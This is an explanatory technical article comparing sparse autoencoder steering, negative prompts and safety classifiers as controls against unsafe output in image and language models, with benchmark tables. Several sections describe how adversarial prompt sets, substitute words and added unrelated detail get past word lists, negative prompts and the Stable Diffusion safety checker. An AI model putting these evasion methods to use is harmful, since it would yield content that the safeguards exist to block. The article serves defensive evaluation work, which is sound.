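# Sparse autoencoder features as safety controls in generative models, compared with negative prompts and safety classifiers

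## Where a safety control can act, and what a sparse autoencoder does

Text-to-image models turn a written description into a picture, and language models turn a prompt into more text. Developers train both on very large collections of internet material, and both can produce output the developers do not want, such as pornography or instructions for a crime. A safety control is any mechanism that makes such output rarer. The established controls either add text to the model's input or run outside the model. A negative prompt names what an image should not contain, a system prompt gives a language model standing instructions, and a safety classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or outputs as allowed or not.

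Since about 2024, researchers have also tried to control models through their activations, the vectors of numbers a model computes on the way to an output. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these activations as a few active features out of thousands. Some features match concepts that a person can name, such as nudity or refusal, and a developer can turn these features up or down while the model runs. Whether this gives better control than a well-chosen prompt or a good classifier depends on where each control acts, what else it disturbs, and how researchers count failures.

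### From prompt to output

Much of the research on images uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly published model from 2022. A request passes through three parts of the model. The first is the text encoder, which splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. Together these vectors form the text embedding.

The denoiser starts from random noise and, as Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, estimates the noise in the current picture at each step. The sampler subtracts a little of that estimate and runs the denoiser again, typically around 50 times. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved this process from pixels into the compressed space of an image autoencoder (unrelated to sparse autoencoders), which saves a great deal of computation. The prompt enters through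 cross-attention, in which each location in the picture forms a query, compares it with a key computed from every prompt token, and takes in a mixture of the tokens' values. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts the denoiser, a U-Net-type network, at about 860 million parameters and the text encoder at 123 million. Finally, an image decoder expands the compressed picture into pixels.

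Newer models keep this order of stages but change the parts. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer that handles text and image tokens together (*Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, 2025).

A language model has no noise and no image decoder. It gives each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and every layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model turns the sum at the final position into probabilities for the next token, the sampler picks one, and the loop starts again with a text one token longer. The cross-attention blocks of an image denoiser follow the same rule. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, write it for each location of the picture as

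output = input + update(input, prompt)

This addition makes internal controls practical, because any vector a developer adds to the sum is available to every later layer. The edit acts at each denoising step in an image model and at each token in a language model, so a small disturbance can accumulate.

### Five places for a control

| Place | What the developer changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text that reaches the model | A system prompt, a list of banned words |
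| Text embedding | The vectors that leave the text encoder | Shifting every token's vector away from a concept |
| Internal activations | The vectors inside the denoiser or the language model | Subtracting a feature at one layer |
| Finished output | Nothing in the model; a classifier withholds the result | The safety checker shipped with Stable Diffusion |
| Weights | The stored parameters of the network | Fine-tuning the denoiser to stop drawing nudity |

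In a language model the second and third places merge, since the token vectors are simply the first value of the residual stream.

Some controls belong to more than one row. A negative prompt is text, but the sampler feeds it to the denoiser at every step through classifier-free guidance, the procedure that strengthens the prompt's influence on the picture. A weight edit can also target the embedding. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes only the text encoder, on 250 pairs of prompts such as "a topless woman in garden" and "a woman in summer dress in garden", until a second network can hardly distinguish the two kinds of embedding. Training takes five seconds, and generation afterwards requires no extra computation. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), an early weight edit known as ESD, fine-tunes the denoiser instead.

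Where a control acts determines which ways of evading it are easy. Schramowski and colleagues scored thousands of real user prompts that tend to yield disturbing pictures and found only 1.5% toxic as text, so a list of bad words would have let nearly all of them through. A check on the finished output depends on whoever runs the software to apply it. On the website lexica.art, the same researchers could generate pictures that Stable Diffusion's own checker withholds.

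### The sparse autoencoder

The usual motivation for sparse autoencoders is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor handles. A sparse autoencoder looks for better ones. It takes an activation x with d numbers, computes a much longer vector z with n numbers of which only k may differ from zero, and rebuilds x from z:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

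x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and the row's product with x measures how strongly the feature responds. The vectors b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest. Each column of W_dec is a feature direction, the vector that an active feature adds to the rebuilt activation. *Llama Scope* (2024), which applies the same design to the language model Llama-3.1-8B, scales every column to length 1, so a feature's value in z equals the distance it moves the activation.

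Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² over millions of activations, without using labels. Researchers match features to concepts afterwards, for instance by comparing a feature's average value on inputs with and without the concept. Older versions enforced sparsity with a penalty on the sum of z, which also shrank values that should have stayed large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with TopK. They also reduced the number of dead features, which stop responding to any input during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died. After they added a second loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss, 7% died in their largest autoencoder.

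Sparse autoencoders range in size from a few thousand features to millions. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, expand the 768 numbers of a text-encoder vector to 3,072 features with k = 32. Surkov and colleagues use 5,120 features with k = 160 in the image generator SDXL Turbo. The largest autoencoder of Gao and colleagues, built at OpenAI for GPT-4, has 16 million features.

This toy example shows the arithmetic for an activation of two numbers, x = (2.6, 0.8), and an autoencoder with three features and k = 2. The bias b_pre is zero, and every entry of b_enc is −0.1. The feature names are invented.

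| Feature | Encoder row | Feature direction | Response | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "person" | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 2.6 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2, "nudity" | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3, "beach" | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0 |

Decoding gives 1.9 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.44, 0.72), which misses x by (0.16, 0.08). Setting the nudity feature to zero and decoding again gives (1.9, 0). The first coordinate drops from 2.44 to 1.9 even though the "person" feature is unchanged, because the nudity direction points partly along the "person" direction. Some overlap is unavoidable because the autoencoder has thousands of directions, and a 768-dimensional space has room for at most 768 at right angles to one another.

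The reconstruction error matters more than its size in the toy case suggests. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older metric that uses setting the activations to zero as its baseline, but zeroing them is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well. A developer who routes every request through such an autoencoder gets worse predictions even when no feature is changed.

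### Reading a feature and writing one

A developer can use z for detection (reading) or intervention (writing). Detection means computing z and checking whether the nudity feature exceeds some threshold, without affecting the model. In an image generator, the encoder runs separately at every location, so detection also produces a map of where the feature is active. Intervention means changing the activation that the later layers receive.

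There are two common ways to write the edit back into the model. One replaces the activation x with the edited reconstruction, (1.9, 0) in the toy case, which also introduces the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The other subtracts only the unwanted part, 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8), from x. This gives (2.06, 0.08) and keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Encoding that vector again still gives 1.9 for "person" but 0 for "nudity".

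In practice, developers often set features below zero. If they set the nudity feature to −2, the decoder returns (0.7, −1.6). ReLU prevents the encoder from producing negative values, so the decoder received none in training, and the denoiser may never have received such an activation either. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that a feature can locate a concept accurately and still be a poor means of removing it. A feature can detect a concept if the two correlate reliably, but editing the feature works only if the later layers respond to that direction as expected, and the reconstruction loss doesn't test for this.

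### Three senses of "controllable"

Papers on steering call their methods controllable, precise or fine-grained without always meaning the same thing. Three properties are worth keeping apart.

A control is graded if its strength can be adjusted and its effect changes accordingly. Schramowski and colleagues offer a graded control with four settings, which cut the share of pictures flagged as inappropriate from 39% to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% in order of increasing strength. A safety classifier's threshold can also be adjusted gradually, but the classifier still either shows or withholds each picture.

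A control is selective if it changes only the target. Farashah and colleagues note that strong edits also affect unrelated prompts, while edits that protect unrelated prompts leave the model vulnerable to attack. When they quadrupled the weight on preserving harmless prompts, image quality improved, but the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts (prompts designed to get past the safeguards) rose from 1.9% to 11.2%.

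A control is predictable if the developer knows in advance what a given setting will do to a new prompt or concept. Sparse features seem less predictable than their readable names suggest. Cassano and colleagues report that four existing methods each involved testing six to nine strengths for every concept before choosing one. A list of banned words, by contrast, is entirely predictable, but its strength can't be adjusted.

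### What the scores measure

Attack success rate is the share of test prompts that yield forbidden output. It is the average of φ(y) over those prompts, where φ(y) is 1 if output y shows the forbidden concept and 0 if not. Kim and Ghadiyaram, among others, also use the term for prompts that nobody wrote as an attack. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. It suits language models and classifiers, but an edited image generator rarely refuses anything, so researchers look for damage to ordinary pictures instead, mostly with two numbers.

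FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns every image into a vector, and the researcher computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

FID is zero when the two sets of images have identical statistics, and lower is better. The reference set is usually a collection of photographs. FID depends heavily on the number of images used. Farashah and colleagues report 13.96 for their edited model with 5,000 images and 46.50 for the same configuration with 1,000. FID also doesn't track what people like. In the study by Schramowski and colleagues, it rose from 14.43 to 18.76 at the strongest setting, yet users judged about 64% of the altered pictures to be as good as the originals or better.

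The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turns the picture and the prompt into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by 100. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 reaches about 31 on everyday captions. The score is too coarse to show whether an erased concept is gone. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of pictures with and without nudity overlap substantially.

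### The I2P prompts

The most common test set is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues released with *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They chose seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images, illegal activity) and described them with 26 keywords. For each keyword, they collected the prompts behind up to 250 matching pictures on lexica.art. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts, averaging about 20 tokens, and the settings needed to regenerate each picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced an inappropriate picture 39% of the time, ranging by category from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

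Real users wrote the I2P prompts, and most of them look innocent. I2P therefore measures how often a model produces inappropriate images in ordinary use. It gives little information about how well the model resists someone who deliberately searches for a prompt that produces such images.

### NudeNet and Q16 as judges

Thousands of pictures per method are too many to inspect by hand, so φ is nearly always a classifier. NudeNet finds body parts in an image and gives each a confidence score. Q16 covers a wider range of unsafe content, including violence and blood. As *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes it, Q16 computes the picture's CLIP vector and checks whether it is closer to a stored vector for safe content or to one for unsafe content. Many studies, including *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025), count a picture as unsafe if either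 classifier flags it.

NudeNet and Q16 both make errors, which Liu and colleagues measured on generated images with known content. When NudeNet flagged nudity it was right 99.6% of the time, but it found only 56.9% of the nude images. Q16 found 5.8% of them, so it adds almost nothing to a nudity count, though it was designed to detect inappropriate content in general. On the I2P prompts as a whole, Q16 tends to raise false alarms instead. Schramowski and colleagues thought these might account for roughly all of the 9% that remained at their strongest setting.

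NudeNet's near-perfect precision also doesn't carry over to pictures from a model that has already been edited, which matter most here. *VisualErase* (2026) reports a set of 118 such cases in which NudeNet flagged 36 and a stricter test for recognisable anatomy found none. Blurred patches, male torsos, armour and puppets had triggered NudeNet. Part of the discrepancy comes from how many pictures in each set show nudity. About half did in the test by Liu and colleagues, so true detections far outnumbered false ones. After a successful erasure few true cases are left, and false alarms can make up most of the count. NudeNet can therefore give a middling score to a model that draws no nudity, and it can also miss nudity from a model with a low score.

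Papers also differ in what they count as nudity. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, while *SHIFT* (2026) counts nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet, armpits and bellies. In the body-part table of *ScaleErasure* (2026), 711 of the 1,042 detections for the unedited model are armpits, bellies or feet, so a method could remove two thirds of the detections just by covering those parts.

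Confidence thresholds differ as well. Kim and Ghadiyaram set NudeNet's at 0.45, many others use 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to suppress false alarms. Reported results also differ for the unmodified model. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the I2P prompts, *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) counts 646 exposed body parts and Cassano and colleagues count 743, while Kim and Ghadiyaram report a share of pictures (17.8%) instead of a count. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) changes the detector version, body-part list and threshold from one test set to the next to match earlier work.

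More accurate detectors are available, but few comparisons of safety controls use them. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated pictures. A commercial moderation service agreed with them on 89.2%, compared with 59.0% for Stable Diffusion's own checker. Even with a weaker detector, a table that tests every method with the same detector at the same threshold can help rank the methods if the gaps are wide, but subtracting percentages across papers is not informative.

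## Negative prompts in Stable Diffusion

A negative prompt is the easiest control to apply to an image generator, so any internal control should outperform it. The sampler uses simple arithmetic to combine the denoiser's separate outputs for the user's prompt and the negative prompt, whereas a language model processes its system prompt together with the rest of its input. This arithmetic makes some of the failures of negative prompts easy to work out on paper.

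### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, wanted to strengthen a description's influence on the picture without training a separate image classifier. During training they drop the description from a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with a description and without one. At each sampling step the network makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

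ε = ε_uncond + s(ε_prompt − ε_uncond)

The guidance scale s multiplies the term in brackets, which is the prompt's contribution to the prediction. At s = 1, the formula gives ε_prompt. Larger values improve individual images but reduce the variety among them. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5.

Stable Diffusion gets its unconditional prediction by running the denoiser on an empty string. A negative prompt takes the place of that empty string, as Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, set out:

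ε = ε_neg + s(ε_prompt − ε_neg) = s·ε_prompt − (s − 1)·ε_neg

Negative prompting requires no training or extra run of the denoiser. As the second form shows, the sampler subtracts a fixed multiple of the negative prediction, whatever the user's prompt.

Suppose each prediction has only two numbers, the first for harmless content and the second for unsafe content. Let s = 7.5, ε_neg = (0, 0.8), and the unconditional prediction be (0, 0).

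| Prompt | ε_prompt | Result with an empty string | Result with the negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly unsafe | (1, 0.6) | (7.5, 4.5) | (7.5, −0.7) |
| Strongly unsafe | (1, 1.0) | (7.5, 7.5) | (7.5, 2.3) |
| Harmless | (1, 0) | (7.5, 0) | (7.5, −5.2) |

In the first row the unsafe coordinate is 7.5 × 0.6 − 6.5 × 0.8 = −0.7, so the negative prompt works. But the subtraction is 5.2 in every row, so the coordinate stays positive for any prompt whose unsafe component exceeds about 0.69. The harmless prompt also has the full 5.2 subtracted, although it has nothing unsafe to remove. Raising s doesn't fix the second row, because s also amplifies the unsafe part of the user's prompt. At s = 15 the result is 3.8. Unlike a steered sparse feature, a negative prompt has no separate strength setting here.

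This is a simplified explanation of why a fixed negative prompt can fail. Real predictions contain thousands of numbers, no single number represents nudity, and ε_neg changes with the image at every step.

### When a negative prompt takes effect

Negative prompts also take effect late. Ban and colleagues traced where in the image each prompt word directs the denoiser's cross-attention, using Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps. In one example, attention for "glasses" in the ordinary prompt settled on a woman's face within four steps, but when the word was a negative prompt, this took until the eighth. The denoiser's predictions for the two prompts share only the noisy image, so the negative prompt can't cancel an object until the object has begun to appear. Over ten pairs of prompts, the influence of negative nouns peaked at about step five, and that of negative adjectives levelled off around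 step ten. When removal failed, the negative prompt's attention settled on the object only when it was nearly complete, and the prompt changed little more than fine details.

Applying a negative prompt early can produce the object it is meant to exclude, which Ban and colleagues call reverse activation. When they applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, glasses appeared in a picture that otherwise had none. They advise switching the negative prompt on partway through generation, which also does less damage to the layout.

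### Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion, the 2022 method of Schramowski and colleagues, was an early attempt to give safety its own term in the formula. It also left the negative prompt free for users, who need it for ordinary purposes. The denoiser makes a third prediction, ε_unsafe, from a fixed list of 20 terms that includes "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "drug use":

ε = ε_uncond + s(ε_prompt − ε_uncond − γ), with γ = μ(ε_unsafe − ε_uncond)

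The sampler computes a weight μ between 0 and 1 for each entry of the prediction. The weight is zero wherever ε_prompt exceeds ε_unsafe by at least a threshold λ, so those entries receive no correction. A warm-up period sets γ to zero for the first steps so that the composition can form, and a momentum term adds part of the earlier corrections to later ones. Each of the four strengths is a preset combination of these settings. The weakest applies corrections only after 15 steps, with a threshold of 0 and no momentum, while the strongest applies them from the first step, with a threshold of 1.

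In the toy example, a full correction turns the mildly unsafe prompt into (7.5, −1.5), close to the negative prompt's result. Schramowski and colleagues likewise observed that their strongest setting often behaves like a negative prompt. Oddly, the three milder settings would leave the strongly unsafe prompt's second entry uncorrected, because it exceeds ε_unsafe by 0.2, which is above their thresholds.

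Safe Latent Diffusion's separate guidance term helped less than its complexity suggests. When Schramowski and colleagues used the same 20 terms as a plain negative prompt, the share of inappropriate pictures on the I2P prompts fell from 39% to 18%. This was about the same as with the second of Safe Latent Diffusion's four settings, and only the two strongest settings did better. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, measured 19% for both methods. On the nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts, they found that the negative prompt let through 94.7% and Safe Latent Diffusion 96.8%. Recent papers mostly use Safe Latent Diffusion as a baseline. In the I2P comparison in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, it lowers the share of inappropriate pictures from 48.9% to 33.7%, and several later methods do better.

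The choice of words probably explains part of the 94.7%. In a 2026 test on the same model, a plain negative prompt of seven nudity-related terms let through only 17–21% of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts. The two tests used different detection rules, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain it. A focused list helped much less with violence, where a negative prompt of five terms, such as "Blood" and "Weapon", still let through 63–76%.

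### Concept Removal Guidance

Those newer figures come from Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, who argue that ordinary negative guidance is badly calibrated because its fixed weight distorts images that lack the unwanted concept but is too weak against prompts designed to produce it. Another recent paper, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argues that compressing many harms into one negative embedding is too coarse for precise removal. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) criticizes the use of a single unsafe condition to define the harm, detect it, shape the correction and decide how long the correction lasts. Separating these jobs cut the success rate of one adversarial prompt set against Safe Latent Diffusion from 88.1% to 16.9%.

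An earlier remedy, *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024), scales the correction by p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the picture contains the concept. This weight grows without bound as p approaches 1. Choi and colleagues also found that with free-text concepts the estimate of p seldom came near 1, so the weight stayed negligible until they adjusted a temperature setting, and the adjustment damaged harmless pictures.

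Their own method asks for no probability. It compares the three predictions directly, and its basic measure of evidence at one step is

evidence = ‖ε_prompt − ε_uncond‖² − ‖ε_prompt − ε_neg‖²

The evidence is large when the prompt's noise prediction is far from the unconditional one but close to the negative one. The formula comes from defining concept presence as the expected log-likelihood of the concept in the finished picture. Bayes' rule turns this into a difference between two divergences, each of which reduces to a squared distance between noise predictions. If Δ = ε_neg − ε_uncond, the evidence equals 2ε_prompt·Δ plus an offset that doesn't depend on ε_prompt.

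During sampling, the method adds two such terms. One averages the evidence from the steps already taken. The other looks ahead by applying the same comparison to the clean picture that the denoiser would predict from the current noisy one, and a constant k sets its weight. If the total is at or below a threshold τ, the sampler leaves the prediction alone. If the total is higher, the sampler makes the smallest change that brings it down to τ, and this change always points along −Δ:

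ε* = ε_prompt − λ₀ · (evidence − τ) / (k‖Δ‖²) · Δ

Setting λ₀ = 1 gives exactly the minimum correction. Choi and colleagues use λ₀ = 1.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 because a larger correction resists attacks better.

The toy example shows how this differs from a fixed subtraction. Computed from the raw predictions at a single step, the evidence is 0.32 for the mildly unsafe prompt, 0.96 for the strongly unsafe one and −0.64 for the harmless one. With τ = 0 and λ₀ = 1, both unsafe prompts end at (1, 0.4), where the second coordinate is halfway between those of the unconditional and negative predictions. The harmless prompt stays at (1, 0).

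### Results on three models

Choi and colleagues tested nudity removal on all three models with three sets of adversarial prompts, P4D, UnlearnAtk and MMA-Diffusion. They used NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6 to detect nudity in the pictures. The FID column measures how much the control changes harmless output by comparing pictures from 1,000 everyday captions with the unmodified model's pictures.

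| Model | Control | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – |
| | Negative prompt | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| | Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| | Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | None | 74.8% | 49.3% | 44.0% | – |
| | Negative prompt | 20.5% | 14.1% | 6.4% | 44.8 |
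| | Dynamic Negative Guidance | 14.6% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 50.3 |
| | Concept Removal Guidance | 6.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 44.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 67.5% | 54.2% | 48.6% | – |
| | Negative prompt | 13.9% | 20.4% | 9.0% | 35.8 |
| | Dynamic Negative Guidance | 13.2% | 18.3% | 2.4% | 34.1 |
| | Concept Removal Guidance | 6.0% | 8.5% | 2.4% | 35.5 |

The gain in safety over a plain negative prompt holds on all three models, but the gain for harmless pictures is large on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and almost nil on the two newer models. Plain negative prompts also work better on the newer models than their reputation on version 1.4 would suggest.

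The scores somewhat overstate the method's effectiveness, because Choi and colleagues tested it on prompt sets they had also used to choose their seven negative terms. They picked the candidates that registered most strongly in images generated from P4D and MMA-Diffusion prompts. When they used eight keywords from the chatbot Grok instead, attack success rose to 5.3% on P4D and 27.1% on MMA-Diffusion, and fell slightly on UnlearnAtk. These rates are still well below those for the plain negative prompt with the same keywords (33.1%, 17.6% and 42.3%). The prompt sets were also fixed in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that an attack adapted to their method might succeed.

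The method works on other concepts too. On three versions of Ring-A-Bell, it reduced the share of violent pictures from 96–99% to 25–30%. In a test of artistic style, 30 people chose among five painters for each picture. They recognised Van Gogh in 84% of the pictures meant to be in his style when the model was unmodified, and in 26% after his style was removed. Guessing would give 20%. Their accuracy on the other four painters stayed at about 80%. But the method covers only the concepts on its list. With the nudity list alone, violent prompts still succeeded 87–91% of the time.

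### Tuning and damage to harmless pictures

With a plain negative prompt, a user can change the wording, the guidance scale and, in some software, the steps at which the prompt applies. Concept Removal Guidance adds a threshold and a separate strength, λ₀. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, lowering the threshold from 45 to 0 cut the success rate of MMA-Diffusion prompts from 21.4% to 7.9%, but raised FID from 31.2 to 52.1. A plain negative prompt gives about the same FID as a threshold of 0, so on this model the threshold accounts for most of the protection of harmless pictures. Raising λ₀ from 1.4 to 2.2 cut attack success from 41.7% to 8.3% with a smaller rise in FID, from 32.5 to 40.4.

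Developers have to search for new settings for each model. Choi and colleagues used a threshold of 30 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 75 on XL and 0 on version 3, and for version 3 they had to raise k from 16 to 1,024. The method also increases the time per image from 3.2 to 4.8 seconds on version 1.4, because the denoiser has to make a third prediction.

None of these dials tells a user how rare the concept will become. Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, argue that the strengths in existing negative guidance correspond to no stated distribution of pictures, and that extra computation can't remove the resulting bias. They start from the distribution they want instead:

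p_target(x) ∝ p(x) · (1 − p(c | x))^λ

Here p(c | x) is the probability that picture x shows the unwanted concept c. A picture with a 90% chance of showing it keeps a tenth of its original weight at λ = 1 and a hundredth at λ = 2. To sample from this distribution, Takagi and Sugiyama generate many pictures in parallel, train a small classifier on them during generation, and reweight or resample them. The result approaches the target distribution as the number of pictures grows, so someone who wants only one picture still has to generate many.

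### Models with little or no guidance

All of this assumes that the sampler uses substantial guidance. The negative-prompt formula multiplies ε_neg by a factor of s − 1, which is zero when guidance is off (s = 1), so the negative prompt has no effect. At s = 1.5, the toy example's strongly unsafe prompt gives (1.5, 1.1), where the second component is only slightly better than the 1.5 it would be with an empty string.

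Developers train some fast models to finish a picture in a handful of steps. The Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 families both include such models, which *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) runs in four steps. According to *VSF* (2025), these models generally work without classifier-free guidance, and forcing it on makes the pictures unusable. In *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025), Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues attribute this failure to the size of the steps. After one large step, the predictions from the positive and negative prompts already describe very different pictures, so the difference between them no longer isolates the unwanted concept. Flux-Dev also lacks ordinary guidance, even though it takes 25 steps in their tests, so speed isn't the only cause.

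Their fix moves the subtraction inside the network. At each attention layer, they compute one output for the prompt and another for the negative prompt, then push the first away from the second. They cap the size of the result and blend it with the original output, because an unconstrained push ruins the image. On Flux-Schnell, a four-step model, this restored visible control over objects such as glasses. However, their reported scores measure image quality with the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry", and a method that improves image quality may still fail to keep out nudity.

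## Safety classifiers, and how adversarial prompts get past them

A negative prompt changes every picture, including harmless ones. A safety classifier only passes or blocks requests and results, so a harmless request that passes yields the same picture as it would without the classifier. A classifier can wrongly pass harmful material or block harmless material, so evaluating it requires both error rates.

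### Word lists and learned prompt classifiers

The simplest prompt classifier is a list of banned words. A user can get past it by choosing a word that isn't on the list, and Li and colleagues consider a complete list of unsafe words infeasible. They also point out that Stable Diffusion can draw a nude when the prompt only describes a woman as "beautiful", a word that no sensible list would ban.

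Learned classifiers compare meanings instead of spellings. Latent Guard, for example, adds a small trainable network to the CLIP text encoder. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), training moves the vectors of unsafe prompts towards those of listed concepts and pushes safe prompts away, and the filter blocks any prompt too close to a listed concept. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) argues that such pairwise comparisons are unstable, and instead compares each prompt with whole distributions of harmless and harmful concepts. GuardT2I uses a language model to translate the text embedding back into ordinary sentences. It then applies a blacklist and a sentence-similarity check to the translation, according to another survey, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (2024). The translation helps with prompts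 that look like gibberish to a person but still mean something to the generator.

### SafeGuider

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the generator's own text embedding as the input to its classifier. Stable Diffusion's text encoder adds an end marker to every prompt, and the marker's vector depends on all the words before it. Qi and colleagues found that these vectors form separate clusters for harmless captions, prompts that replace explicit words with milder ones, and nonsense strings with a hidden meaning.

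Their classifier is a three-layer network that takes the marker's 768 numbers and returns a safety score p between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 80% of a collection of 19,860 prompts, minimising

loss = −mean(log p) over harmless prompts − mean(log(1 − p)) over unsafe prompts

Each group has its own average, so the larger group doesn't dominate. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes to the denoiser unchanged. For any other prompt, a second step searches for words to delete until the score exceeds 0.8, while keeping the new embedding reasonably close to the original. The user then gets an image instead of a refusal.

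The table compares SafeGuider's classifier with other filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The three middle columns give the share of unsafe prompts that got through, and the last column gives the share of harmless everyday captions each filter blocked.

| Filter | I2P, sexual | Ring-A-Bell, sexual | P4D | Harmless captions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0% | 25.9% | 70.2% | 1.0% |
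| Azure Content Moderator | 82.0% | 2.1% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0% | 1.7% | 14.7% | 35.1% |
| GuardT2I | 25.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 47.7% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker (images) | 40.3% | 7.4% | 28.8% | 0.6% |
| SafeGuider | 5.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The other two open-source text filters stop far more unsafe prompts than the commercial services do, but GuardT2I also blocks almost half of the harmless captions. Only SafeGuider has low figures in every column.

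The choice of test prompts probably makes SafeGuider look better than it is. All the harmless prompts in the training and test sets are image captions. At least some of the unsafe training prompts read like requests from art websites and include an artist's name, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the two styles apart. The test also counts every I2P prompt as unsafe, although Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates an inappropriate image from these prompts only 39% of the time. A filter that blocks 94.5% of the sexual I2P prompts must therefore block many requests that would usually have produced harmless images. Harmless requests written in the style of art websites would test over-refusal better than captions do.

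Qi and colleagues also use "attack success rate" in two ways in this study. For filters, they count any prompt that gets through, whatever the picture shows, while for edited models such as ESD, they count prompts that produce unsafe pictures. ESD's 77.9% on P4D and OpenAI Moderation's 70.2% are therefore not comparable, even though they appear in the same table.

The second step is less safe than refusing every prompt the classifier catches. After the deletions, NudeNet's nudity detections fell by 82–93%, depending on the prompt set, whereas refusal would have removed all of them for the prompts that were caught. The second step is also slower, since the classifier adds only 0.04 seconds to a 65-second generation, while the full procedure takes 77 seconds on average. The approach also works on Flux, a newer model with two text encoders. After Qi and colleagues retrained the classifier for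 the second encoder, the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's sexual prompts fell from 96.4% to 0.4%.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The checker that ships with Stable Diffusion examines the finished picture. As *DiffGuard* (2024) describes it, CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a vector v, and the checker compares v with 17 stored vectors. Each stored vector cᵢ represents a sensitive concept and has its own threshold tᵢ:

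block if cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any i

The user then receives a black image. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts 20 concepts instead of 17, including "nude" and "sex".

The cosine depends on everything in the picture, so unrelated content can lower it. As a simplified example, suppose the picture's vector consists of a nudity part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length w at right angles to it. Its cosine with the nudity concept is then 1/√(1 + w²), which is 1 for w = 0, 0.71 for w = 1 and 0.45 for w = 2. The nudity is equally explicit in all three cases, but a threshold of 0.6 would miss the last one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* summarises an early study which found that unrelated detail in a sexual prompt can get the picture past the checker. The study also found that the checker mainly covers sexual content and does not cover blood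 and other disturbing material.

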